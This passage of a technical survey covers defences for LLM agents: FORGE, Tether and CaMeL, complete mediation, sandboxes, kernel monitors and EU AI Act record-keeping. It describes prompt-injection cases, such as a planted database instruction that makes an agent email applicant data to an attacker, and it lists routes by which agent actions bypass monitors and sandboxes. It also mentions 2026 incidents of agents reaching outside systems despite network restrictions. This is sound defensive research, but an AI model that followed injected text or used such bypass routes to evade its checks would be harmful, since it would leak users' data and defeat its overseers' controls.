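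The finer rules recovered 29 percentage points of useful work, but the total was still 21 points lower than with no enforcement. FORGE refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 harmless runs, and the agent completed only 36 of those runs. Many companies would find this unacceptable. Letting a model choose the tools in advance preserved more work and still stopped most of these attacks, although that defence offers no guarantee.

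The remaining 0.9% is 43 runs. In 33, FORGE blocked every call the attacker wanted, but the benchmark counts the attempt as a success. In the other 10, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE doesn't check in this setup. Without the repeated request, three attacks got past the rules themselves. The user wanted a hotel in Paris on certain dates within a price limit, and the attacker's injected request was for the most expensive hotel on the same dates. The rules didn't cover the price limit, so FORGE allowed the booking.

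Enforcement raised average success in the τ²-bench customer-service tests, which used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 50 airline tasks, each run four times per model, the average rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

The airline gain came entirely from the 33 combinations of task and model in which FORGE issued at least one denial. Their success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. For the other 117, it was 84.8% both with and without FORGE.

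The airline rules were mostly business rules, such as adding bags only when the customer asks for them, so they provide little evidence about the downsides of following data. After a denial, the airline agents still finished the task in 52 of 68 runs, compared with 36 of 151 in AgentDojo. This is probably because the airline rules blocked mistakes, which the agent could correct, while AgentDojo's data-flow rules often blocked a step that the task needed.

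### The same upload, allowed and then denied

FORGE learns what an agent does from structured tool calls. An agent with a shell is harder to follow, because a command such as `python report.py` doesn't show which files the script will open or where it will send them. Sistla and colleagues designed Tether for this case. In their example, the agent may read a sensitive inventory, `servers.csv`, and may upload public status reports to GitHub, but it must not upload the inventory:

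| Command | Action that Tether infers | Label of `report.txt` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload `report.txt` | upload from file to GitHub | Public | allow |
| 2. Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | copy from file to file | becomes Sensitive | allow |
| 3. Upload `report.txt` | upload from file to GitHub | Sensitive | deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule that considers only the command must treat them the same way. A rule that allows an upload only if the file's label is at or below Public can handle this case and longer chains of copies. If the agent copies the inventory through five temporary files, each copy keeps the inventory's label. If the agent then overwrites the report with a public template, the report's label drops back to Public and the agent may upload the report again.

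A copy also leaves the agent's own label unchanged, because the contents never enter the model's prompt. If the agent instead prints the inventory to the screen, everything it writes afterwards is labeled Sensitive.

Tether has to know what a command does before the command does it. It solves this with a trial run:

1. It starts the command in a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
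2. It traces the command's *system calls*, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or use the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates the trace into a few abstract actions. If a process has read one file and then writes another, Tether records a copy, and if it has read several, a combination of them.
4. It checks these actions against the policy and updates the labels. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the held requests. Otherwise it throws the layer and the requests away.

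The third step is deliberately cautious. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes "hello" to `b.txt`, Tether treats this as a copy and gives `b.txt` the label of `a.txt`.

### What Sistla and colleagues proved, and what they tested

Tether's policies are written in Lean, a programming language that also supports mathematical proofs, which a small program checks. Sistla and colleagues proved some facts about all policies, including that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial and that a blocked action leaves every label unchanged. For the policy in their experiments, they also proved seven statements about action sequences of any length, including that Secret data never leaves the local network.

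The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't show that the third step above translates system calls correctly. The guarantee also depends on the Linux kernel, the tracer, the disposable layer and the proxy. Security engineers call the components that must work for a guarantee to hold the *trusted computing base*, and this one is large compared with the small monitor Anderson had in mind.

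The researchers tested the translation instead. They generated random chains of file operations, carried them out in many different ways and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash attack the system on ten tasks. Early versions missed tricks such as hard links, which give one file a second name. After repairs, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0%. The repairs worked against this attacker, but other gaps may remain.

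The main test replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and system-administration tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with auto mode, Anthropic's model judge for coding agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5:

| | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
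| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto mode | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether isn't better on every measure. On LinuxArena, the judge that had read the policy missed two attacks but blocked far fewer harmless runs than Tether did.

The 100% covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and had a meaning that Tether could represent. The researchers left out:

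- runs they couldn't replay, because they couldn't imitate an outside service or because the attack began only after the agent had finished
- runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether doesn't follow in detail
- attacks that only somebody who understands the content could recognise, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit

The paper gives no count for the first group. The second group accounts for 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. Tether can intercept these runs with a rule that forbids all background processes and database access, but such a rule would also stop a lot of ordinary software work, and the paper reports no false positive rate for it. The third group accounts for 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena, and no flow rule would catch those attacks.

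The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages refer to all replayable runs or only to those outside the main test. If they refer to all replayable runs, the main test covered at most about 36% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% of LinuxArena. The exclusions also favour Tether in the comparison, since a model judge can at least try to recognise malicious code.

The false positive rates may also be higher in practice. The researchers revised their policy with the help of a language model until it stopped blocking too many harmless benchmark runs, so the policy was already fitted to runs of this kind. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 involved undeclared hosts. A company might want to know about those 57 runs. The other 17 were blocked because of searches such as `grep -r`, which opens every file in a folder.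 Tether then treats the agent as having read any secrets there, even if the search found nothing in them.

### Planning before reading

FORGE and Tether let the agent read what it likes and check what it does afterwards. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a different design, CaMeL, in which untrusted text never reaches the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. A *privileged model* sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the running example, the plan might be:

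```
offer   = read_file("vendor/offer.pdf")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this document", offer)
send_email(to="manager@company.com", body=summary)
```

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model. It can make the summary false, but it can't add a step that opens the confidential file, because the plan was complete before any model read the vendor's document.

Separating the models isn't enough by itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply, and the plan then sends the reply as intended. The attacker has changed the data without changing the steps. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and a policy checks the tags before each tool call. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they differ from the unforgeable references described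 under access control.)

Tags can miss information that travels through a choice. Suppose a plan contains these lines, and the value of `merger_is_on` comes from the confidential file:

```
reply = "no"
if merger_is_on:
    reply = "yes"
send_email(to=vendor, body=reply)
```

Neither word comes from the file, so tags that follow only copied data leave both untagged, yet the vendor learns whether the merger is on. The interpreter could tag everything assigned inside the `if`, but when the merger is off, that line never runs and "no" is sent untagged. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes such a leak in CaMeL, through a branch that the program doesn't take. One leaked bit may be tolerable, and most flow-control systems accept about that much. CaMeL also has a strict mode that tags values according to the choices they depend on. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes this mode as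 designed to close the channel but doesn't analyse the mode.

A finished plan also lets a program check every path through it before the first tool runs, as CaMeLoT by Nikolaou and colleagues does. The program can therefore check rules such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed", which a monitor that observes one run can't enforce. If the plan fails, the checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The checker assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans.

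Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the drop in completed AgentDojo tasks under CaMeL "comparatively modest". One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL, so their assessment isn't independent. The drop also depends heavily on the kind of task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the design has no solution for tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data. If a user says "Complete the to-do list in this file", the privileged model would have to plan without access to the list.

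Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the protection can disappear when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants from a database where the attacker had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent had the data summarised, then asked a third agent in plain English to send the summary to Julie, including the summary in the same message. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole message as its user's request and added an email to the attacker. Each agent had followed its own plan correctly, but the summary lost its untrusted label when it became part of an instruction.

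Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two differ little, probably because few of the benchmark's attacks target the handover between agents. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

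## Whether every action reaches the check

The guarantees of Progent, FORGE and Tether all assume complete mediation, meaning that every action reaches the check. No policy can provide this by itself. Suppose a company installs a monitor with a rule against emailing outsiders. If the agent can act only through tool calls, and the monitor checks all of them, the company can rely on the rule. If the agent also has a shell, it can get around the same rule by writing a script that contacts a mail server without calling `send_email`.

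Complete mediation is therefore a property of a deployment, meaning the whole arrangement of programs, credentials and network connections around an agent. If R is the set of relevant actions that the agent can perform and M is the set of actions that pass the check, complete mediation requires

R ⊆ M.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing company agents, limits its guarantees to actions that reach a component that applies its rules. Even a rule that denies everything by default has no effect on other actions. The design therefore calls for an audit that lists every path by which an agent can change something outside its boundary. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a similar system for fleets of agents, also excludes from its guarantees any actions that bypass the components it instruments.

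Such a list has to include some easily forgotten routes. *ZeroGate* (2026) names retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service's software library, shell subprocesses and background workers. Companies often start with a trial in which the check records its decisions without enforcing them. The trial can reveal missing routes, but it can't show that the check would have stopped anything.

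A designer can miscount the paths in their own system. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel. The paper's first version claimed that the check covered all of 123 paths. After a recount, Son revised the total to 59, of which 43 go through a check, ten only read data or touch nothing that the policy governs, and six reach resources without any check.

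### Four places for a check

| Position | What the check sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the harness and its tools | The full contents of each request that passes through | Tools that run locally, direct network connections |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments and the session so far | What a script does once it is running |
| Policy engine in the agent's own process | The argument values of each function call | What a script does, and often the tool's name and the session |
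| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses, which process started which | The tool, the session and the meaning of the contents |

A policy engine that runs in the agent's own process is easy to install, often as a software library, but it may be easy to tamper with. Son points out that code running in the same process has the same privileges as the library, so it can skip the check, replace the checking function or change the verdict. This is a serious problem if the agent can run its own code in that process, but less so if it can only call a fixed list of tools.

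The kernel is better protected, and a monitor there can observe more because the kernel handles every program's system calls, whether or not a tool call led to them. On Linux, monitors often use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. These programs attach at points called hooks.

But kernel monitoring doesn't show the purpose of these events. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions, notes that kernel hooks intercept system calls such as `connect` and `write`, not "send email" or "query database". In the running example, a kernel monitor would record a process opening the confidential file and later connecting to the company's mail service. The connection might look the same whether the email was for the manager or the attacker. Writing the rules is also laborious because some Linux system calls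 do almost the same thing. *ClawLess* (2026), which maps an agent's permissions to system calls, gives `open` and `openat` as an example.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, give some idea of how many rules a kernel monitor could enforce. They studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents and found 1,361 policies:

- 29% concern a single event that the kernel can observe, such as deleting a file.
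- 16% concern several events, such as running the tests before committing code.
- 38% require reading a file's contents.
- 17% concern only the agent's reasoning, communication or style.

A kernel monitor like theirs could therefore enforce about 45% of the policies. Many of these still need someone to fill in details, such as which command runs the tests.

### Blocking without a policy decision

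A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. If an agent's sandbox has no network connection, a script inside it can't send the merger plans anywhere, and no component has to judge whether sending them would be acceptable. A default-deny network similarly blocks every connection except those to listed destinations.

A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out secret keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

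A sandbox restricts only the processes inside it, which may not be the whole agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's file tools, local MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). A sandbox setting that stops shell commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it, although separate permission rules can. To put everything behind one boundary, a company has to run the entire Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program.

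Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic, if someone turns it on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless another setting forbids this. GitHub states that the firewall around its Copilot agent covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, and not MCP servers.

AI companies reported incidents in 2026 in which agents reached outside systems despite network restrictions.

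A network restriction that works as intended still doesn't control what the agent sends to a permitted address. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this with a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a status report to an approved service. In the attacks, a hidden instruction told the agent to do harm, for example by sending a secret to that service. They ran two sets of tasks under several configurations, for totals of 110 and 300 runs.

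With a restrictive sandbox alone, none of the attacks caused harm. But the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the smaller set and 12 of 24 in the larger one, because the sandbox blocked every upload. Singh and Srinivasa then added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends requests to approved destinations for the agent. This made uploads work again, but it also let attacks succeed when they put the secret in an approved upload.

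The researchers then had the mediator refuse any upload that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. All the harmless runs succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. The study used one small local model and tasks they wrote themselves, so its rates don't tell us much about other agents. It does show that a useful exception to a network block needs its own check on what is sent, and that simple text matching may not be enough.

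### Fifteen paths and eight designs

In November 2026, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect and worked out which of them different deployments check. They considered eight designs:

1. no enforcement
2. a gateway for tools that the harness calls over HTTP, the protocol of the web
3. the same gateway with a default-deny network
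4. the same again, with calls to local tool servers also routed through the gateway
5. the harness's own permission checks
6. those permission checks plus a gateway for HTTP tools
7. a policy engine in the agent's process
8. enforcement in the kernel

For each path and design, an action has three possible outcomes. It is *checked* if it crosses a point where a policy applies. It is *prevented* if something other than the policy blocks it, such as a default-deny network. It is *bypassed* if neither happens. Some outcomes depend on how the system is deployed.

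The table shows the results for designs 2, 4 and 8. Designs 5, 6 and 7 have identical results, so they share a column:

| Path | HTTP gateway | Gateway for all tools, default-deny network | Harness or agent's process | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool runs inside the harness and changes only memory | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| Tool inside the harness uses files or the network directly | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
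| Harness starts another program | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Agent's code connects directly to the network | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Agent's code asks a local service to act or pass on data | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Call to a local tool server through pipes | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
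| Call to a local tool server by another local channel | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool itself calls another tool server | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Agent delegates to a sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Agent hands a task to a scheduler or background service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Program keeps running after the tool call ends | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
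| Harness acts on the model's text without a tool call | bypassed | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Harness sends a tool server a request other than a tool call | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Tool server sends a request back to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

The kernel covers 13 of the 15 paths unconditionally. Five paths bypass every design that covers less than the kernel: direct operations by a tool inside the harness, local services, schedulers, programs that outlive their call, and requests from a tool server. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks doesn't cover any of these five, but it lets a company inspect the same tool call in more detail.

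Some of these ratings are debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools as examples of direct operations, which they say bypass harness checks. But according to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules apply to these tools before they run. The harness can see the tool's name and the requested path, even if it doesn't observe the file operation, so "bypassed" seems too harsh a rating for them. The ratings for harness checks plus a gateway also look too low in two rows. A gateway alone may catch a tool's call to another server or a request that isn't a tool call, and adding harness checks shouldn't change that.

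The list of fifteen paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues developed it from existing harnesses in discussions with two AI models, and their method doesn't guarantee that they found every path.

### What the runs measured

Toyoda and colleagues then tested the designs with a fixed workload of 15 actions. It is a coincidence that there were also 15 paths. Seven actions were tool calls, and eight wrote files, started programs, read credentials or connected directly to the network. The test program replayed the workload through a real harness without a language model, so every run attempted the same actions.

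Each check reported its decisions, but those reports couldn't include actions that never reached the check. The researchers therefore compared the reports with kernel records from a separate eBPF sensor, Tracee, which they treated as ground truth. When a check reported denying an action, they looked for traces of that action in the kernel records. They also started each measurement only after the check had denied a test action, since actions that got through while it was still starting up would have looked like bypasses.

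| Design tested | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP gateway | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | all bypassed |
| HTTP gateway, default-deny network | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | two prevented, six bypassed |
| Gateway for all tools, default-deny network | all checked | two prevented, six bypassed |
| Harness checks, or policy engine in the process | all checked | all bypassed |
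| Harness checks and HTTP gateway | all checked | all bypassed |
| ActPlane, in the kernel | all bypassed | seven checked, one bypassed |

Eight of the 15 actions took effect unchecked when harness checks and a gateway were combined. The test used existing software, with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and a harness called Pi. The number depends on how many actions of each kind the researchers chose to include. A company whose agent has no shell and no way to run code might have far fewer unchecked actions.

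ActPlane, the kernel monitor built by Zheng and colleagues, also missed eight of the 15 actions, but nearly all of them were ones the harness checks had covered. It missed every tool call and one direct network message. ActPlane and the harness checks would apparently have covered 14 of the 15 actions between them, but Toyoda and colleagues never ran them together.

A monitor can check an action and still make the wrong decision about it. With a badly written policy, it could check all 15 actions and allow every one. ActPlane checked seven actions, allowed six and stopped one, an attempt to start a program. The study measured only coverage. It included no attacker and didn't test whether the policies were any good.

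The 15 actions also used only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, local tool calls through pipes, direct operations and direct network connections. The results of the runs matched the analysis for these four. The ratings for the other 11, which include schedulers and programs that keep running after their call ends, are based only on reasoning.

### What a position allows and what a product does

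According to the analysis, enforcement in the kernel covers both kinds of tool call in the workload, yet ActPlane checked none of them. Toyoda and colleagues attribute this gap to ActPlane's hooks. The kernel handles the events behind these calls, but a product checks only the events it has hooks for. Zheng and colleagues promise only that ActPlane checks "every event delivered to a configured hook". A buyer of a kernel product therefore needs to know which hooks it has.

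Coverage can also depend on the machine. ActPlane worked on one Linux kernel version but failed to load on two others that the researchers tried. Where it worked, it ran in a mode that uses tracepoints and, according to Zheng and colleagues, could kill a process only after the operation had happened. This may be soon enough to stop a program that has just started, but it would be too late for data that has already left the machine.

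ActPlane does much better in its own tests, which measure something different. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the projects they had studied and prepared 190 recorded runs, 114 of which broke a rule. Some runs broke it directly through a tool call, and others inside a script or another harmless-looking file. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%, and almost none of those inside such files. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 runs that followed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for the tool-call systems. It slowed agent workloads by 1.9%.

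These results are consistent with the guardscope runs. A forbidden commit inside a script starts a program, which ActPlane's hooks can detect, whereas the guardscope workload included tool calls that its hooks didn't cover.

The tests also show that explanations help agents comply. A kernel normally refuses an operation with only an error code. When ActPlane told the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% without the explanation.

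### Combining coverage with meaning

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* recommends kernel checks as a backstop to checks that use information about tools and sessions. The kernel can enforce simple prohibitions, such as a ban on opening certain files, even when a script tries to open them. A gateway or the harness can decide cases that depend on the user's request.

The two kinds of check can also share information. *AgentSight* (2025) records both an agent's traffic with its model and its kernel events, and matches them to recover what a system call was for. Tether, described earlier, infers the meaning of shell commands from their system calls. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes the reverse. A check first uses the tool, the agent's identity and the origin of its data to work out which system calls the tool needs. The kernel then limits the tool and every process it starts to those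 calls.

This could stop a file-reading tool from opening a network connection. It wouldn't help much with the email tool in the running example, which needs a connection to the mail service for every message, so the tool-level check would still have to control the recipient and contents. The proposed guarantee also covers only the tool and its descendant processes. If the tool is allowed to hand a task to a scheduler, the scheduler will run the task outside those processes, where the list doesn't apply.

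## What compliance documents show

A customer or regulator usually can't inspect a company's kernel hooks or replay its agent's runs. They get documents instead, and each kind of document supports a different claim:

| Document | Claim it supports | What it might contain in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Managers intended something | "Confidential files must not leave the company" |
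| Technical file | The developer designed and tested the system in a certain way | A list of the agent's tools and the results of injection tests |
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a process for managing AI | Confirmation that the company reviews its AI risks regularly |
| Auditor's report, such as SOC 2 | An auditor examined the controls the company described | A finding that managers approved the agent's access rights |
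| Log | Software recorded an event | `send_email`, 14:02, allowed |

A policy is not evidence that any program enforces it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) gives the example of coding agents, which often get their rules from a file that the harness loads. If the harness never loads the file during a session, the agent still produces code, and nobody can tell from the code whether the rules were in force.

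ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, roles, risk reviews and internal audits that an organisation uses to manage AI. Janssen (2026) points out in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an assessor can certify that this management system operates, but that the standard doesn't define what a record must contain to establish a particular fact. Because the certificate covers the organisation, a customer can learn little from it about what an individual agent did in a particular case.

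SOC 2 is an American reporting standard for companies that handle other companies' data. The company describes its controls, and an independent accountant examines them against set criteria. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, which the auditor usually checks by testing a sample of cases. The auditor tests the controls the company described, so if those don't include a monitor that blocks confidential emails to outsiders, the auditor doesn't test for one.

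These examinations find real faults. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product in the US. Access reviews, which SOC 2 auditors expect to see, found that the agents' accounts had permissions that no job role justified. Nobody had misused these permissions, so a monitor looking for harmful actions would have found nothing.

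### When an agent counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act makes some of these documents compulsory for *high-risk* systems. Whether an agent belongs in this class depends mainly on its purpose, and there are two ways in:

- **Sensitive uses.** Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, assessing creditworthiness, education and migration management.
- **Product safety.** The system is a product covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party assessment. Medical devices are an example.

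A provider may conclude that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk of harm and so isn't high-risk. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. This exception never applies to systems that profile people.

The agent in the running example summarises vendor documents and sends email, so it's probably not high-risk, and the duties below wouldn't apply to it. They would apply if the company used the same agent to rank job applicants. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. A company that turns a general-purpose agent into a recruitment tool can become the provider of a high-risk system.

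*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended text, the original supplier of a repurposed system must give the new provider technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The amendment also includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, but this doesn't make agents high-risk.

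### The duties and their dates

Five articles cover most of the documentation and oversight that matter for an agent:

- **Article 11, technical documentation.** The provider must write a file that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities enough information to assess it. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's design, data, testing and oversight measures. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.
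- **Article 12, logging.** The system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, a copy of the legal text, gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation.
- **Article 14, human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They need to be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The measures have to match the system's autonomy, so an agent that acts alone needs more of them.
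- **Article 19, the provider's logs.** Providers must keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control, for at least six months. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the matching entry in the Act's general list of provider duties.
- **Article 26, the deployer's duties.** Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

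An agent's records may be spread across several companies. The deployer might hold the harness's log, while the model's supplier and the operator of an outside tool server each hold their own. Retention duties cover only the records each company controls, so they may not require anyone to keep a complete history of a run.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

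Some guidance from 2026 still uses the old date. For example, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the deadline as 2 August 2026. Janssen sensibly advises readers to check the dates in the Official Journal.

Systems on the market before the new dates do not have to meet the duties until their design changes significantly. If public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A company that replaces its agent's model every few months will have to judge whether each new model is a significant change.

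### Why a log isn't oversight

Suppose the agent in the running example were high-risk, and its log contained these two lines:

```
14:01  read_file   allowed
14:02  send_email  allowed
```

The log records events automatically, which is at least part of what Article 12 requires. But nobody can tell from it whether a secret left the company, because the same two lines would appear if the agent had read a public brochure and emailed a colleague.

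Janssen turns this observation into a test for records. Let E(r) be the record of a run r, and let D(r) be the true answer to a yes-or-no question about that run. The record can answer the question only if there is a procedure f such that

f(E(r)) = D(r) for every run r in scope.

If two runs leave the same record but a compliance question has a different answer for each, no procedure can reliably answer that question from the record alone. More careful reading or a better auditor won't help, because the record doesn't contain the necessary information.

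Janssen argues that to answer this kind of question, a record must include both *typing* and the *relation* that the question is about. Typing connects events to the categories in the rule, such as "confidential file" and "outside recipient". The relation might be whether the email's contents came from the file. Adding file names and addresses would improve the log above, but it still wouldn't show that relation. FORGE records relations of this kind in its graph.

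He works through four questions:

| Question | What the record needs besides the events |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The category of the data, and whether the channel led outside |
| Could a human have intervened? | Who had the authority to stop the action, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | A link from the source to the message, and which side each is on |
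| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | What the user granted and revoked, with scope and times |

Logging doesn't fulfil the duty of human oversight, because Article 14 is about what people can do while the system is operating. In the running example, the agent can read the file and send the email within seconds. If nobody is watching, or the person watching can't stop it, even a perfect log only records that nobody intervened.

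Better evidence would be a record showing that the email waited for approval from 14:02 to 14:09, that a named employee saw the recipient and the attachment, and that she could have rejected the email. IAPP similarly asks deployers to demonstrate oversight with a named reviewer who has authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, rather than with an organisational chart.

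Janssen doesn't claim that Article 12 requires typed records, or that a record with both features fulfils Article 14. Such a record may still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or deliberately false. Kainan and Hershman note that a digital signature doesn't show that a record is complete or true. Some transfers also leave no link that can be recorded, for example when an employee reads a secret on one screen and types it into another.

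The argument is partly true by construction, because Janssen starts from a bare log that lacks the information in question. He acknowledges that the test would be trivial if the logs companies already keep contained both features. He plans to give three panels of experts the same cases and compare how many questions each panel answers correctly. One panel will get bare logs, one will get logs that also link events, and one will get logs with both links and legal categories. The July 2026 report contains no results, so we don't yet know how much the extra information helps people who review logs.

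### What the logs of a credit product lacked

The account by Guda and colleagues gives some evidence about real logs. The company it describes had previously combined fixed rules with manual review. It handled about 100 cases a day, with a median time of two to three days. With agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers.

US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, and the reasons must describe the factors it actually considered. The company therefore had to be able to start from one applicant's case and work back to everything that influenced the decision. None of the agent frameworks it used produced such a record without extra software. The logs were good enough for debugging, but several things were missing:

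- **The case.** The log recorded tool calls but didn't connect them to the applicant they concerned.
- **The path between agents.** One agent fetched documents, another drew conclusions and a third combined the results. Logging each model's input and output separately didn't show which document had contributed to which reason.
- **The version of the policy.** The company needed to show which approved version of its rules the agent had applied.

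The company fixed the first problem by requiring every tool call to carry the case number. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the whole chain of calls from that number alone. But the existing tools had no place for a case number, so developers had to change and retest each one. Guda and colleagues conclude that companies should build this kind of record into their tools from the start.

They also describe an automatic completeness check. When the agents finish a case, a program collects all its events and tests five conditions:

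1. Every event carries the right case number, with no gaps in the sequence.
2. The agents used only the tools allowed for their role.
3. They applied an approved policy that was in force at the time.
4. No personal data reached the model.
5. The basis of the decision can be reconstructed from the record.

If a condition fails, the system sends the case to a person and doesn't save the decision. Guda and colleagues prove that a case passes exactly when all five conditions hold. Like FORGE's guarantee, their proof assumes complete mediation and true facts. It also assumes that nobody can alter the log. They call a passing case "compliant", but a court might still find it unlawful. They acknowledge that a complete record may describe a wrong decision.

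The completeness check also can't prevent some harms, because it runs after the tools have run. It can hold back a credit decision that nobody has acted on, but it can't recall an email that has been sent. The system does check each tool call for permission beforehand, but in the running example the agent has permission to send email.

All of this evidence comes from one deployment, described by people who worked on it, and the underlying records are confidential. The finding that logs lacked case numbers is specific enough to be believable. Other companies can easily check their own logs for the same gap, but we can't tell from one deployment how common it is.

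### What documents cover and runtime checks don't

Some important facts about a system never appear in its tool calls. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants with a model that learned from a company's past hiring, and the company used to hire few women. Each call to the ranking tool has valid arguments and permission to run, so a monitor could correctly allow every call while the system discriminates against women. To find the problem, somebody has to examine the training data or compare the results for men and women.

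In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turned the Act's requirements into a list of questions for the developers of such systems. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. An enforcement component might supply evidence on a few, such as logging and security. Most of the others require people to make judgements and write them down.

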